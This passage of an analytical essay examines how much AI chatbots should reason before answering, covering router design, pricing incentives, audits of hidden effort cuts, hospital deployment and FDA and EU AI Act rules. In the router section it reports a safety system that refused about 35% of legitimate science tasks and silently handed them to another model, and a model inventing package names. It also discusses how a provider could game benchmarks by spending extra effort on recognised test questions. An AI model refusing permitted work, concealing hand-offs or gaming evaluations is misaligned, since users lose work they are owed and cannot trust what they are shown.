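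The complaint about secrecy is the strongest, because a person who doesn't know about the switch can't correct a mistaken one. A preference for GPT-4o's tone is a weak reason to withhold a safer reply from someone who may be in danger. People on each side of the dispute mostly overlooked the delay. A reasoning model takes longer to reply, and someone in a crisis shouldn't have to watch a blank screen. As with the parent whose child has swallowed warfarin, the system should give the emergency number first and do its longer reasoning afterwards.

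Newer models do some of this routing internally. In February 2026 Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking in Claude Code, which lets the model decide how much to reason about each step. According to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression*, Cherny examined five transcripts from a user who had already selected high effort and found that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made up a version number, part of a code identifier and a list of software packages. The model may have skipped reasoning because such details look like simple recall. The same could happen with a question about the safe daily dose of paracetamol.

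### Recognising a question that matters

If a router looks only at difficulty, it estimates how much the answer would improve with more reasoning. To choose well, it also has to estimate how bad a mistake would be compared with a delay. As before, extra time is worthwhile if it is less than L times the fall in the error rate, where L is the longest wait worth accepting to avoid one error.

Suppose more thinking would cut the error rate on a chess problem by 30 percentage points, and the player would wait up to ten seconds to avoid a mistake. The improvement is then worth a three-second wait. For the man with the antibiotic, the error rate might fall from 20% to 2%. If muscle damage is as bad for him as waiting a day, that improvement is worth a wait of more than four hours, far longer than the 90 seconds the answer takes. On the paracetamol question, extra thinking might remove only one error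 in a thousand, but if an error is again as bad as waiting a day, even that is worth an 86-second wait. A router that measured only difficulty would give the most time to the chess problem, where extra thinking is worth the shortest wait.

The stakes are usually uncertain, so the router needs a threshold for how likely a query must be to be grave before it gets the slow setting. The drift-diffusion figures used earlier give a rough estimate. If one unit of time is ten seconds, treating a grave query (with an L of 1,000 units) as an ordinary one (with an L of 10) is about as bad as ten minutes of waiting. Treating an ordinary query as grave is only as bad as 20 seconds of waiting. The router should therefore choose the slow setting whenever the chance that the query is grave exceeds about 3%. A 50% threshold would miss many of the grave queries the router is meant to catch.

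At such a low threshold, most alarms will be false. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a router catches 90% of these messages and wrongly flags 1% of all others. Out of a million messages, it catches 450, misses 50 and raises almost 10,000 false alarms. Only 4.3% of the flagged messages contain such signs, but that is still above the 3% threshold, so on these figures the router does more good than harm.

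The result depends on false alarms doing little harm. If the switch also irritates people or gives them a worse answer, and this is as bad as another two minutes of waiting, a false alarm is as bad as a 140-second wait instead of a 20-second one. The same router would then do more harm than good, since it should switch only when the chance of a grave query is above about 19%.

Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 show how disruptive false alarms can be. They sent suspect requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, describes what happened on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and handed over to Opus 4.8 partway through. The system recorded the switch only in a separate log, so a customer who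 read just the response would have blamed Fable 5 for Opus 4.8's work.

These safeguards were meant to prevent misuse, not to give anyone a more careful answer. But a medical router built on similar methods could make similar mistakes, and high-stakes questions may be harder to recognise than biology questions. The pharmacy student and the man with seven medicines can type the same words. When the wording doesn't make the stakes clear, the chatbot could ask whether the person is taking these medicines now. The answer might be more useful for routing than any analysis of the wording. A few users would give a false answer to get more reasoning, but on a question like this the extra reasoning would cost the provider only cents.

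### Who pays for a longer answer?

Whether the provider gains or loses when its model thinks longer depends on how it charges. At the prices given earlier for GPT-5.6 Sol, the 3-second reply costs a customer 0.3 cents and the 90-second reply 9 cents. The calculations here leave out the muscle damage and assume that the provider spends half of those prices on serving the answer. If it charges by the token, the longer reply raises its profit from 0.15 cents to 4.5 cents. If the customer has a flat-rate subscription, the longer reply brings in no extra revenue and costs the provider 4.35 cents more.

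A provider has a reason to set effort too high if it charges by the token and too low if it charges a flat rate. Customers object when they can see the cost. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* that the model's effort control arrived as business customers were growing more concerned about high AI bills.

Under flat-rate pricing, usage limits cap the provider's loss, and a subscriber who chooses high effort reaches the limit sooner. Some subscribers will then buy extra credits or a more expensive plan, so the provider may end up gaining from high effort.

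paddo (2026), in *Two Meters*, shows how differently one release can affect the two kinds of customer. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it said the model cost up to 45% less than Fable 5. Two days later, a summary of complaints on Reddit had subscribers to the Max plan exhausting a five-hour limit in as little as 15 to 20 minutes. Anthropic had cut only one price, for rereading stored text, from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens. In ten days of paddo's own records, such rereading had accounted for 67% of the cost of Fable 5 at list prices, so the same work would now cost about half as much. But the cut applied only where Anthropic bills by the token. A subscriber got the new model's larger appetite without the discount.

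The lower default of March 2026 fits the flat-rate incentive, since it affected Claude Code, which many people use on a subscription, but not Anthropic's developer interface. That doesn't prove Anthropic wanted to save money, because developers who use the interface set the effort level themselves, and the frozen screens were a real problem. A lower effort level saves both time and money, so an outsider can't infer the motive from the change. Anthropic later raised the default, to xhigh for Opus 4.7, which presumably required more computation per task. This suggests that customer complaints can outweigh the saving.

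Maier objects to the plan to test high effort on Teams and Enterprise customers first, because customers with more expensive contracts would get more computation under the same model name. Charging more for more computation is ordinary business and easy to defend for programming, but it is harder to defend for medical questions, because a frightened parent is just as likely to have a free account as an expensive one.

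Competition restrains a provider mostly on things customers notice. When OpenAI temporarily lifted a usage limit in July 2026, Willison argued that it was winning users from Anthropic, whose subscribers didn't know how long they would keep access to Fable 5. Programmers also notice when their code stops working. The man whose reply left out simvastatin has no reason to switch to a competitor, and if he develops muscle damage, he may never connect it to the chatbot. The provider therefore bears only a small part of the harm from such errors. In the earlier example, a company that bore a tenth of the harm chose a threshold that made errors ten times as common.

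### Catching a change nobody announced

Maier compares the lowered default to the Phoebus cartel, in which the big lamp makers agreed in 1925 to limit light bulbs to 1,000 hours. The makers had an engineering argument, because a hotter filament gives more light for the same power but burns out sooner. Maier objects that the sellers chose the tradeoff in their own interest and didn't tell the buyers. The comparison is only partly fair to Anthropic, which announced the March change in the product and let Claude Code users reverse it. It would fit much better if a provider kept the label "high" and quietly reduced the reasoning behind it.

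An outsider could look for such a change by testing accuracy. They would need about 2,900 questions before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 77%. At nine cents a question, the test would cost roughly $530, which a consumer organisation could easily afford. But it would have to run the first half of the test before anyone suspected a problem.

Counting reasoning tokens takes far fewer questions. If repeated answers to the same question typically vary in length by 40%, about 50 answers before and 50 after are enough to detect a 20% cut. But a shorter answer isn't necessarily worse, since OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to get more done with each token. Counts from everyday work are also hard to interpret. Schmalbach's *GPT-5.6 Sol Uses Twice the Tokens of GPT-5.5* compares about 1,700 programming sessions with each model over two 14-day periods. The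 average rose from 7.3 million tokens per session to 16.5 million. Those totals cover everything the models read and wrote, and they come from different sessions, so they explain why Schmalbach's subscriptions ran out sooner but don't show which model reasoned more.

The token count also comes from the provider, and the customer usually can't see the reasoning. Maier points out that Claude Code has by default hidden it from the screen since February 2026 and left it out of the records on the user's computer, though users can change this. *CoIn* (2025) proposes a partial remedy in which the provider would commit to a coded fingerprint of each hidden token, and an independent auditor would check the total and sample some of the content for relevance. In tests, this caught inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time. It would help protect customers who pay by the token from being overcharged. Subscribers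 worry instead that the model thinks too little, and an accurate count would help them only if someone had kept the earlier counts for comparison.

A provider could also replace the model itself. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from Meta's published weights. At 11 of them, the answers differed by more than chance would explain. This method needs a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for GPT-6 or Claude. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on a model's text could miss subtle substitutions, such as a compressed version of the same model or a swap on only some requests.

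Maier points out that a provider could recognise questions from public benchmarks and put extra effort into answering them. Published scores would then stay the same while ordinary customers got less effort. Maier offers no evidence that any company does this, but because one could, steady benchmark scores can't rule out a cut. An auditor can avoid this problem by writing new questions and sending them from ordinary accounts, mixed with everyday requests.

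Records of real work avoid it too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes how Stella Laurenzo, an engineer outside Anthropic, audited 6,852 Claude Code session files. Few customers have that many records or the skill to analyse them, and the man with the antibiotic has only one conversation to go on.

Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware that can certify which model produced an answer. For effort settings, the certificate would have to cover more than the weights. In March 2026 the weights of Opus 4.6 hadn't changed, so the model would have passed an identity check. The provider would also have to certify the effort value it applied, the instructions it added and any switch to another model, and attach that record to the answer.

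## The user or the deploying organisation as the one who chooses

A provider can measure how much accuracy an extra minute of reasoning adds, but it doesn't know what a minute's wait or a mistake would mean to the person asking. The user often does. A hospital that builds the model into its own service can know something about both the accuracy gain and what delays and mistakes would mean to the people using it.

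### Three people with the same question

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether adrenaline is safe for a person who takes the heart and migraine drug propranolol. Adrenaline is still the first treatment for a severe allergic reaction, but propranolol can weaken its effect, so the patient may also need a second drug, glucagon. Suppose a 5-second reply gets something important wrong 10% of the time and a 60-second reply 2% of the time. The extra 55 seconds reduces the chance of a mistake by 8 percentage points, so the slower reply is worthwhile for anyone who would wait more than about eleven and a half minutes to avoid a certain mistake.

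The fast reply better suits a student revising for an exam, because she would wait only perhaps two minutes to avoid a mistake and has a textbook to check.

The second person is a worried parent whose daughter carries an adrenaline pen for a nut allergy. A doctor has just prescribed propranolol for the girl's migraines, but she hasn't taken the first tablet yet. A wrong answer could be fatal, and the parent would gladly wait a day to avoid one, so she should get the slow reply. She can also ask a pharmacist in the morning.

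The third is a nurse whose patient is struggling to breathe. Either a wrong answer or a delay could kill the patient. If an error is as bad as a five-minute delay, the nurse should get the fast reply. The nurse can also quickly check the ward's emergency protocol or ask a nearby doctor, so they probably shouldn't be waiting for a chatbot at all.

A router that receives only the question can't distinguish between these people. Each of them could choose the right speed with one tap, without telling a company anything about a sick child or a patient. Letting them choose also fits Jeffrey's view that the people who act on advice should apply their own values to it.

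But users know how long they can wait better than they know the stakes. The parent understands the danger because she has lived with the allergy for years. The man with the antibiotic didn't know that muscle damage was possible, so he had no reason to ask for a 90-second answer. None of these people knows the error rates at each speed.

### Why users can't judge what they need

Economists call a product a credence good when the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs, and the customer can't be sure what they needed even after buying it. A driver whose car runs well after an expensive repair, for example, doesn't know whether a cheap one would have been enough. Clothes and wine are not credence goods, because shoppers can inspect clothes before buying them and judge a wine by drinking it. Darby and Karni introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount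 of Fraud* (1973).

The outcome can make an expert's decision look better or worse than it was. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives the example of a mechanic who changes brake shoes too early. The new ones work just as well as they would if the old ones had been faulty. A toothache also doesn't prove that the dentist missed something at the last check-up.

Sun and colleagues argue that reasoning effort is a credence good, meaning that customers can't easily tell, even after buying it, whether they needed it. A correct answer at high effort doesn't show that the effort was necessary, and few people will pay to run the task again at a lower level to find out. Customers can therefore be billed accurately for reasoning they didn't need.

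Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways in which such a market can fail, and each has a counterpart in reasoning models:

- Undertreatment: the customer needs an expensive service and gets a cheap one. The man with the antibiotic needed 90 seconds of reasoning and got three.
- Overtreatment: the customer needs a cheap service and gets an expensive one, such as a minute of reasoning about a pharmacy's opening hours.
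- Overcharging: the seller bills for a service it didn't provide, such as reasoning tokens that the model never generated.

In their model, customers at least notice undertreatment, because the car still doesn't work. The man was in a worse position than the driver because the reply he received looked complete.

A mechanic examines the car and recommends a repair, whereas a chatbot with an effort menu leaves customers to choose the effort level themselves. This protects them from a seller who recommends too much, but they have to choose without expert advice on how much effort their task needs.

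### Remedies from garages and clinics

One remedy is verifiability, which means the customer can check which service the seller provided. Drivers can check a repair by asking the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot. Sun and colleagues want providers to make reasoning charges verifiable in a similar way and to specify what each effort level controls.

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theory, verifiability can also prevent undertreatment and overtreatment, because it leads sellers to set prices that earn them the same profit on every service. Using the earlier figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, the 3-second reply costs the provider 0.15 cents and the 90-second reply costs 4.5 cents. If the provider added one cent to each, it would charge 1.15 or 5.5 cents and have no financial reason to prefer either.

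Liability requires the seller to provide a service that is good enough. The theory predicts that sellers will then charge one price for everything, which removes any reason to do unnecessary work. A flat-rate chatbot subscription also has a single price, but the provider may not be liable for inadequate service, so it can profit from doing too little work.

These predictions depend on several assumptions, including that customers are alike in what they stand to lose. The student and the parent plainly aren't.

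*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested the remedies in an experiment with 936 people. Sellers set prices for a high-quality and a low-quality service, and buyers decided whether to trade without knowing which one they needed. The seller then learned what the buyer needed, chose a service and charged for it. A buyer who needed the high-quality service but got the low-quality one still paid and received no benefit.

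Liability made the market far more efficient, while verifiability had at most a minor effect. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds changed little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers without liability still often provided a service too poor to help.

If reasoning models are similar, an accurate token count would protect customers from overcharging but do little for the man with the antibiotic. Liability would suit his case better. But the experimenters imposed liability by removing the option of an inadequate service, whereas he would have to discover that his answer had left something out before he could hold anyone liable.

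A third remedy is to separate advice from sale. Many countries don't let doctors profit from the drugs they prescribe. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes an American study in which doctors ordered many more MRI scans after they bought their own scanners and could bill for the scans. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (Bester and Dahm, 2014) shows that, in its model, hiring one expert to diagnose and another to treat can always produce the best outcome.

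A reasoning model's effort level could be chosen by someone who doesn't sell tokens, such as a hospital that deploys the model or a company that runs an independent router. The router company would have no reason to recommend too much or too little reasoning, but it would have to measure the speed-accuracy curve that the provider already knows.

### What users do with the choice

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model had to select one from a menu. Few did, according to Sam Altman's figures for free users and subscribers to the $20 Plus plan. Among Plus subscribers, the share who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from 7% to 24% after the launch of GPT-5 (Dataconomy, 2025). Willison (2025) took the figures as evidence of how few people had used the menu to upgrade from the standard model, GPT-4o.

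On a typical day, 93% of Plus subscribers didn't use the reasoning models included in their subscription. Many of them may have had only easy questions, in which case they chose well. The figures count people rather than questions, and OpenAI was raising its limits on reasoning at the time. Even so, the number of Plus subscribers who used reasoning more than tripled, which is hard to explain by a sudden increase in difficult questions.

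After OpenAI withdrew automatic reasoning from its free and cheapest plans that December, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* suggested that the company was betting people wouldn't notice. They probably wouldn't, because the quality of a credence good is hard to judge even after using it. In May 2026, OpenAI was rolling out another fast model, GPT-5.5 Instant, as the default for all users, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

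Defaults also influence experts. Many of the Claude Code users who stayed on medium effort in spring 2026 were programmers who could test the results.

The Decoder argues that OpenAI should have taught people that a slower answer can be better instead of removing the router. It also describes an "Answer now" button that lets ChatGPT users cut the reasoning short. This would suit the nurse well, but someone who presses the button out of impatience can't know what warning the model was about to find.

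### What waiting does to people's judgment

Experiments suggest that speed and presentation affect how good an answer seems, even when the content is the same. Users may therefore fail to recognise a poor answer, which would make it hard for them to learn the right effort level by trial and error.

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people use a chatbot for writing or advice tasks. GPT-4o wrote all the answers, and the software delayed the start of each one until 2, 9 or 20 seconds had passed. On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers 5.76 for thoughtfulness after a 2-second wait and about 6.1 after the longer waits. Ratings of trust didn't differ significantly.

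Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and 14% suspected a technical problem. A company could therefore make a shallow answer seem more thoughtful by adding a pause. The differences were small, though, and the tasks were things like writing a slogan or improving an email, where a mistake would have done no harm.

Delays seem less welcome in conversations with virtual characters. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 25 of 54 participants said they chose their favourite character mainly because it responded quickly, and the researchers concluded that delays also affected trust.

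The largest study comes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. When a model had already answered the same question, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually, or showed the stored one all at once. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found 265 answers that had appeared both ways. Excluding ties, the identical text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also called it incorrect more often when it appeared all at once.

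This comparison of two displays shows that people's votes on answers depend partly on how the answers are presented, not that people prefer more reasoning. A provider that set its effort levels by such votes could easily mistake a pleasant display for better content.

Chen and colleagues also examined 324,029 conversations in which both answers appeared gradually. Answers that took longer because of busy servers received no more votes, but each doubling of the wait lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23.1%. Most of the drop came from very long waits. The share of visitors who continued was 3.6 percentage points lower in the slowest tenth of conversations, where the median wait was 111 seconds, than in the fastest tenth. A 90-second answer might therefore lead to slightly fewer follow-up questions, which is acceptable if the answer includes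 a warning that the short one leaves out.

### What a deployer can find out

A hospital, unlike its patients, can run hundreds of questions at every effort level and compare the results with its pharmacists' answers. It can then learn how often a certain kind of patient needs high effort, though not whether a particular patient does.

Suppose a hospital has 200 past questions about medicines with answers its pharmacists have checked. It runs the model on all of them at both low and high effort.

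| | High effort right | High effort wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Low effort right** | 188 | 2 |
| **Low effort wrong** | 6 | 4 |

Low effort gets 190 of the 200 questions right (95%), and high effort gets 194 (97%). The difference could be luck. If each changed answer were equally likely to be a correction or a new error, there would be a 29% chance of eight changes splitting six to two or more unevenly.

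If the hospital tested each effort level on different questions, it would need about 1,500 questions per level to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 95% accuracy from 97% at the usual significance level. If it used the same questions for both, it would need about 780, assuming that high effort corrects 3% of answers and introduces errors in 1%, as in the table. At five minutes per question, a pharmacist would need 65 hours to check the answers to all 780.

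The hospital has to choose a level in the meantime, and 200 questions are enough for a sensible provisional choice. If it starts with no view about what share of the changed answers will be improvements, then after six improvements and two failures it should put the chance that high effort is more accurate at about 91%.

If high effort adds 30 seconds per question and prevents two errors per hundred, staff wait 25 minutes for each error avoided. If it prevents only one error in 500, they wait a little over four hours. That much waiting is still reasonable to avoid a dangerous drug combination, but not to avoid a spelling mistake.

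The pharmacists should therefore read the eight changed answers, which would take less than an hour. If the six corrections concern wording and the two new errors are missed interactions, low effort is the safer choice despite its lower score.

### A minimum, a fallback and a record

Once the hospital has chosen an effort level, it can make that level the minimum for questions about medicines. Staff could raise the effort but not lower it, except in an emergency. The hospital can also send doubtful answers to a pharmacist, but it has to test the confidence score it uses to identify them.

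Freyer and colleagues tested 13 "decision models", which choose among given options and attach a probability to each, on the same medical exam questions as their reasoning models. One, JEV, gave at least 90% probability to 877 of its 1,273 answers, and only 1.7% of those were wrong. If pharmacists reviewed every answer below 90%, they would check 31% of JEV's answers and see 134 of its 149 errors. Another model, Solar Decide Flash, was wrong on 12.8% of the answers that met the same threshold. A hospital that switched models and kept its threshold could let through more than seven times as many errors per accepted answer.

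Some models' probabilities also change from one run to the next. Freyer and colleagues point out that if the same answer gets 89% in one run and 91% in another, a pharmacist will see it only after the first run. A hospital could partly guard against this by running borderline questions more than once.

The hospital should record the model version, the effort level, the time taken and any use of the fallback for each answer. If a patient comes to harm, investigators can then check whether the model ran at the level the hospital had tested. The hospital could also rerun one question in a hundred at the highest effort and have a pharmacist review any answer that changed. At nine cents per rerun, this would cost a service with 1,000 questions a day 90 cents a day, plus the pharmacist's time.

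A law firm could do the same with its past cases. A small clinic with 30 checked questions and no statistician probably couldn't, and would have to rely on tests run by larger organisations with similar patients.

### The deployer's own cost pressures

A hospital pays its staff while they wait. At the average American wage that Sun and colleagues use, a 30-second wait costs 28 cents, and the extra reasoning adds about 3 cents at GPT-5.6 Sol's standard price. In the example with two fewer errors per hundred questions, the hospital pays about $15 for each error it avoids.

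That is worth accepting if the error could injure someone. But a hospital, like a provider, notices delays more easily than mistakes, so a manager who has to cut costs could lower the effort level and notice the savings but not the additional mistakes.

A pharmacy chain's incentives are different because its customers wait in their own time. It pays for the tokens and loses some customers who give up, so it too may prefer short answers. A law firm that bills by the hour may not mind a slow model if the client pays for the wait.

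Deployers also have reasons for caution that individual users lack. A hospital may face a lawsuit or lose its reputation after an error. It also handles enough questions to see patterns in its mistakes, if someone looks for them.

### When users choose for other people

When a nurse accepts a hasty answer, the patient bears the risk without having chosen it. So does the client of a lawyer who accepts a quick summary of the case law. Sometimes the risk falls on strangers. A man who asks whether he can drive after taking a new allergy tablet and accepts a careless answer endangers other people on the road.

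This is a strong objection to leaving the choice entirely to users, because their right to take risks with their own health doesn't extend to other people's.

Professional duties offer some protection when a user chooses the setting on someone else's behalf. A nurse has to act in the patient's interest, and usually knows more about the patient than the provider or the hospital's managers do. But a tired nurse can press "Answer now" as easily as anyone else, and the patient can't see which setting produced the advice.

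A minimum reasoning time set by the hospital protects the patient better, because the nurse can still choose a longer time but not a shorter one. The minimum has to allow for emergencies, since a 60-second wait on every medical question would harm a patient who can't breathe. The hospital could let staff override the minimum and record each override, so that it can check later whether the emergencies were real.

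A driver uses the chatbot directly, without an organisation such as a hospital in between, so the provider or the law has to set any minimum that protects other road users.

### Should accuracy cost extra?

If users choose their own effort level and pay for it, people with more money can buy better answers. Altman's figures already show a gap. Even with the router, 24% of Plus subscribers used reasoning on a given day, compared with 7% of free users.

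The gap matters most where the free default does little or no reasoning. On the medical exam questions, turning reasoning on helped far more than raising the effort level did. Someone who pays for the highest setting may therefore do little better than someone on a lower one, but both may do much better than someone whose chatbot doesn't reason.

People accept unequal quality in many services, and nobody is wronged if a subscriber gets a better answer to a crossword clue. Unequal quality is harder to justify for the parent with the adrenaline pen, because her daughter's risk doesn't depend on her income. Closing the gap would also cost little. If 2% of a million free questions a day were about medicines, a 90-second answer to each would cost about $1,800 a day at list prices.

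Inequality comes from differences in knowledge as well as money. Free users of ChatGPT have a Think button, but they have to know that it exists and when to use it. Knowledge can also make a large difference with other credence goods. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations.

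Sellers may also treat poorer customers worse. In a field experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 recommended some anyway. They did so more often when the patient appeared to be of low socio-economic status. With a chatbot, the more likely harm is too little reasoning, and a free Think button won't help people who don't know their question needs more thought.

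## The regulator as the one who chooses

A nurse's patient has no say in how long a chatbot reasons, and neither does a pedestrian endangered by a driver who is drowsy from a new allergy tablet. Regulators can protect such people by setting limits that providers, hospitals and users all have to respect. But regulators know less about the model than the provider does, and less about the patient than the nurse does.

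### The law's own tradeoffs

Legislators and courts have long traded accuracy for speed, through rules that the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes called "a concession to the shortness of life". Besides the filing deadlines and drug trials mentioned earlier, Cooper and colleagues point to preliminary injunctions, which American judges can issue before a full trial to stop someone from acting. The judge has to decide on incomplete evidence because waiting could do irreparable harm.

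Cooper and colleagues want officials to treat the tradeoff between speed and accuracy in computer systems as adjustable. Engineers would build tools that show how accurate a system is at each speed, and officials would judge whether the chosen setting is acceptable. Engineers can measure the uncertainty, but how much risk the public should bear is a political question.

Cooper and colleagues' main example is the self-driving car. A car that takes an extra half-second to make sure there is a pedestrian ahead may kill her, whereas a car approaching a pothole can slow down and look more carefully. In 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian after its software had spent more than six seconds without settling on what was in front of it. They call the car neither accurate nor efficient. Its speed-accuracy curve was bad, so choosing a different point on it would not have been enough. A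 regulator of reasoning models also needs to distinguish a poor model from a poorly chosen setting, because a higher effort level may not fix a poor model.

Much of the argument carries over to reasoning models. The parent whose child has swallowed warfarin is like the car facing a pedestrian, and the man with the antibiotic is like the car approaching a pothole. Cooper and colleagues also warn that companies can present a value judgment as a mere implementation detail, as many do when they set default effort levels. Reasoning models are even easier to examine in one respect, because a tester can run the same question at every effort level.

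The comparison fails in other ways. A crash is obvious and brings investigators, but a patient whose muscles are sore because a chatbot left out a warning about simvastatin may never suspect the chatbot. Recalls, which the road safety agency relies on, would therefore work poorly. A car also has one main use, while a chatbot answers questions about both opening hours and overdoses. Many of the technical tools that Cooper and colleagues propose are for computers that have to share data quickly, which isn't the main difficulty when one model answers one question.

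They propose no specific policies, even for cars. Medical devices are a better example of how a regulator can control an operating point in practice.

### A threshold that regulators have reviewed

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and shows a clinic whether to refer the patient to an eye specialist. Its makers ran a trial that enrolled 900 people in primary care. They committed in advance to flagging more than 85% of people with the disease (sensitivity) and clearing more than 82.5% of people without it (specificity). The software reached a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

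Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, of whom 200 have the disease. At those rates, it misses 26 of them and sends 74 healthy people to a specialist. If the clinic lowered the referral threshold to raise sensitivity to 95%, specificity would fall to about 79% in a simple model where both groups' scores follow normal curves of equal width. The clinic would then miss 10 people with the disease and refer 166 healthy ones. The evidence in the FDA's review supports the threshold used in the trial but provides much less information about any other.

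This threshold balances two kinds of error, not speed against accuracy, but a regulator could treat an effort level similarly. The makers of a medical chatbot would commit to targets in advance and test it at a stated effort level. They would also report how often it gave no answer, just as the makers of IDx-DR measured the share of people whose eyes the system could photograph well enough.

Software changes more often than most medical devices, so since the end of 2022 US law has allowed device makers to seek approval for future changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what harm they could do. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

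A plan for a medical chatbot might allow any effort level at which the chatbot misses at most 2% of serious interactions in a fixed test and delivers 95% of its answers within 30 seconds. Its maker could then change the default as quickly as Anthropic did in the spring of 2026, but only after the new level passed the test.

### When nobody has time to check

US law exempts medical software from the FDA's device rules if, among other conditions, it supports a health professional's judgment and lets them review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document of 29 January, gives an example close to the case of the man with the antibiotic. A program in which a clinician enters several drug names and reads about their known interactions can qualify for the exemption.

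Software for critical, urgent decisions does not qualify, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The FDA adds that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, increases under time pressure. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against certain programs that estimate a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but it does intend to enforce them if the program predicts trouble within the next 24 hours.

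The FDA had published an earlier version on 6 January. National Law Review reported that it still contained a passage treating urgency as a breach of a different condition, that the software must not replace the clinician's judgment. The FDA deleted some such references in the later version. Urgency now matters mainly because it prevents independent review.

This makes sense for the nurse whose patient is on propranolol and struggling to breathe. A tool for checking medicines on an ordinary ward round could be exempt, while a tool for emergencies would be a device. However, the guidance sets no response time for either, so a model that reasons for longer could reduce the nurse's scrutiny by leaving her less time to check its answer. If she has two minutes to decide, a 5-second reply leaves 115 seconds for checking and a 90-second reply leaves 30.

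The man with the antibiotic is in a different legal position from a doctor who asks the same question. The FDA considers software that advises patients or caregivers to be a medical device, although it chooses not to enforce the rules for some lower-risk products. Whether the rules apply also depends on what the maker intends the software to do, so a general chatbot that happens to receive medical questions may fall outside them.

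### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, a legal category narrower than the high-stakes queries discussed here. This category covers AI for certain listed purposes, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software using a patient's data to detect drug interactions is a medical device. A pharmacy chain's chatbot that checks a customer's medicines could therefore be high-risk.

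In the European Commission's edition of the EU AI Act, *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout a system's life. It sets no numerical minimum, but the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. *Article 13* requires those instructions to cover any foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, the computing resources the system needs, and the measures that allow people to oversee it. Under the Act's rules on human oversight, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard its output or stop the system, and deployers must assign oversight to people with suitable training.

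Neither article mentions effort levels or response times, but on a careful reading they cover both. A lower effort level is a foreseeable circumstance that could affect accuracy, and so is a server at capacity. A medical system that shortened its reasoning on busy Monday mornings might also fail the requirement to perform consistently.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 for the listed purposes and August 2027 for products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie their start to the completion of technical standards, but Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set them at 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

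Systems already on the market by then stay outside the rules until they undergo "significant changes in their designs", although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A pharmacy chain that launches its chatbot in 2027 would therefore have a reason to leave the design alone, or to argue that a new effort level doesn't change the design.

The duties may also shrink for products such as medical devices. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a new clause lets the Commission limit some duties, including those on accuracy and instructions, where product safety law already protects people equally well. The Commission has until August 2027 to adopt the details.

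### Is the effort level part of the system?

Suppose a provider has its system assessed at high effort, and a hospital then lowers the effort to medium to save time. The Act treats a change as a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If the hospital's change meets that test, the system counts as new and needs a new assessment, and the hospital takes over the provider's duties.

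*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European think tank CERRE, describes a close parallel. A retailer's personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to lower the score job applicants need to be shortlisted. Nobody has altered the code or the training data, but the risks may have changed. CERRE considers the case unclear and asks the Commission for guidance, which the Commission must provide under Article 96 of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Apple, Microsoft and others supported or commented on the series the paper belongs to, and a narrow definition would save such companies work.

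An effort level should probably count as part of the system whenever changing it lowers the declared accuracy. Recital 128 of the EU AI Act lists a change of operating system among the changes that may affect compliance, and a cut in reasoning effort could easily affect a patient more.

Providers can largely avoid the problem by having several effort levels assessed at the start and declaring the accuracy of each. A later switch between levels would then be foreseen, much as under an American change plan. CERRE describes this as a strategic choice for providers, because a broad first assessment takes more work but leaves less to reassess later.

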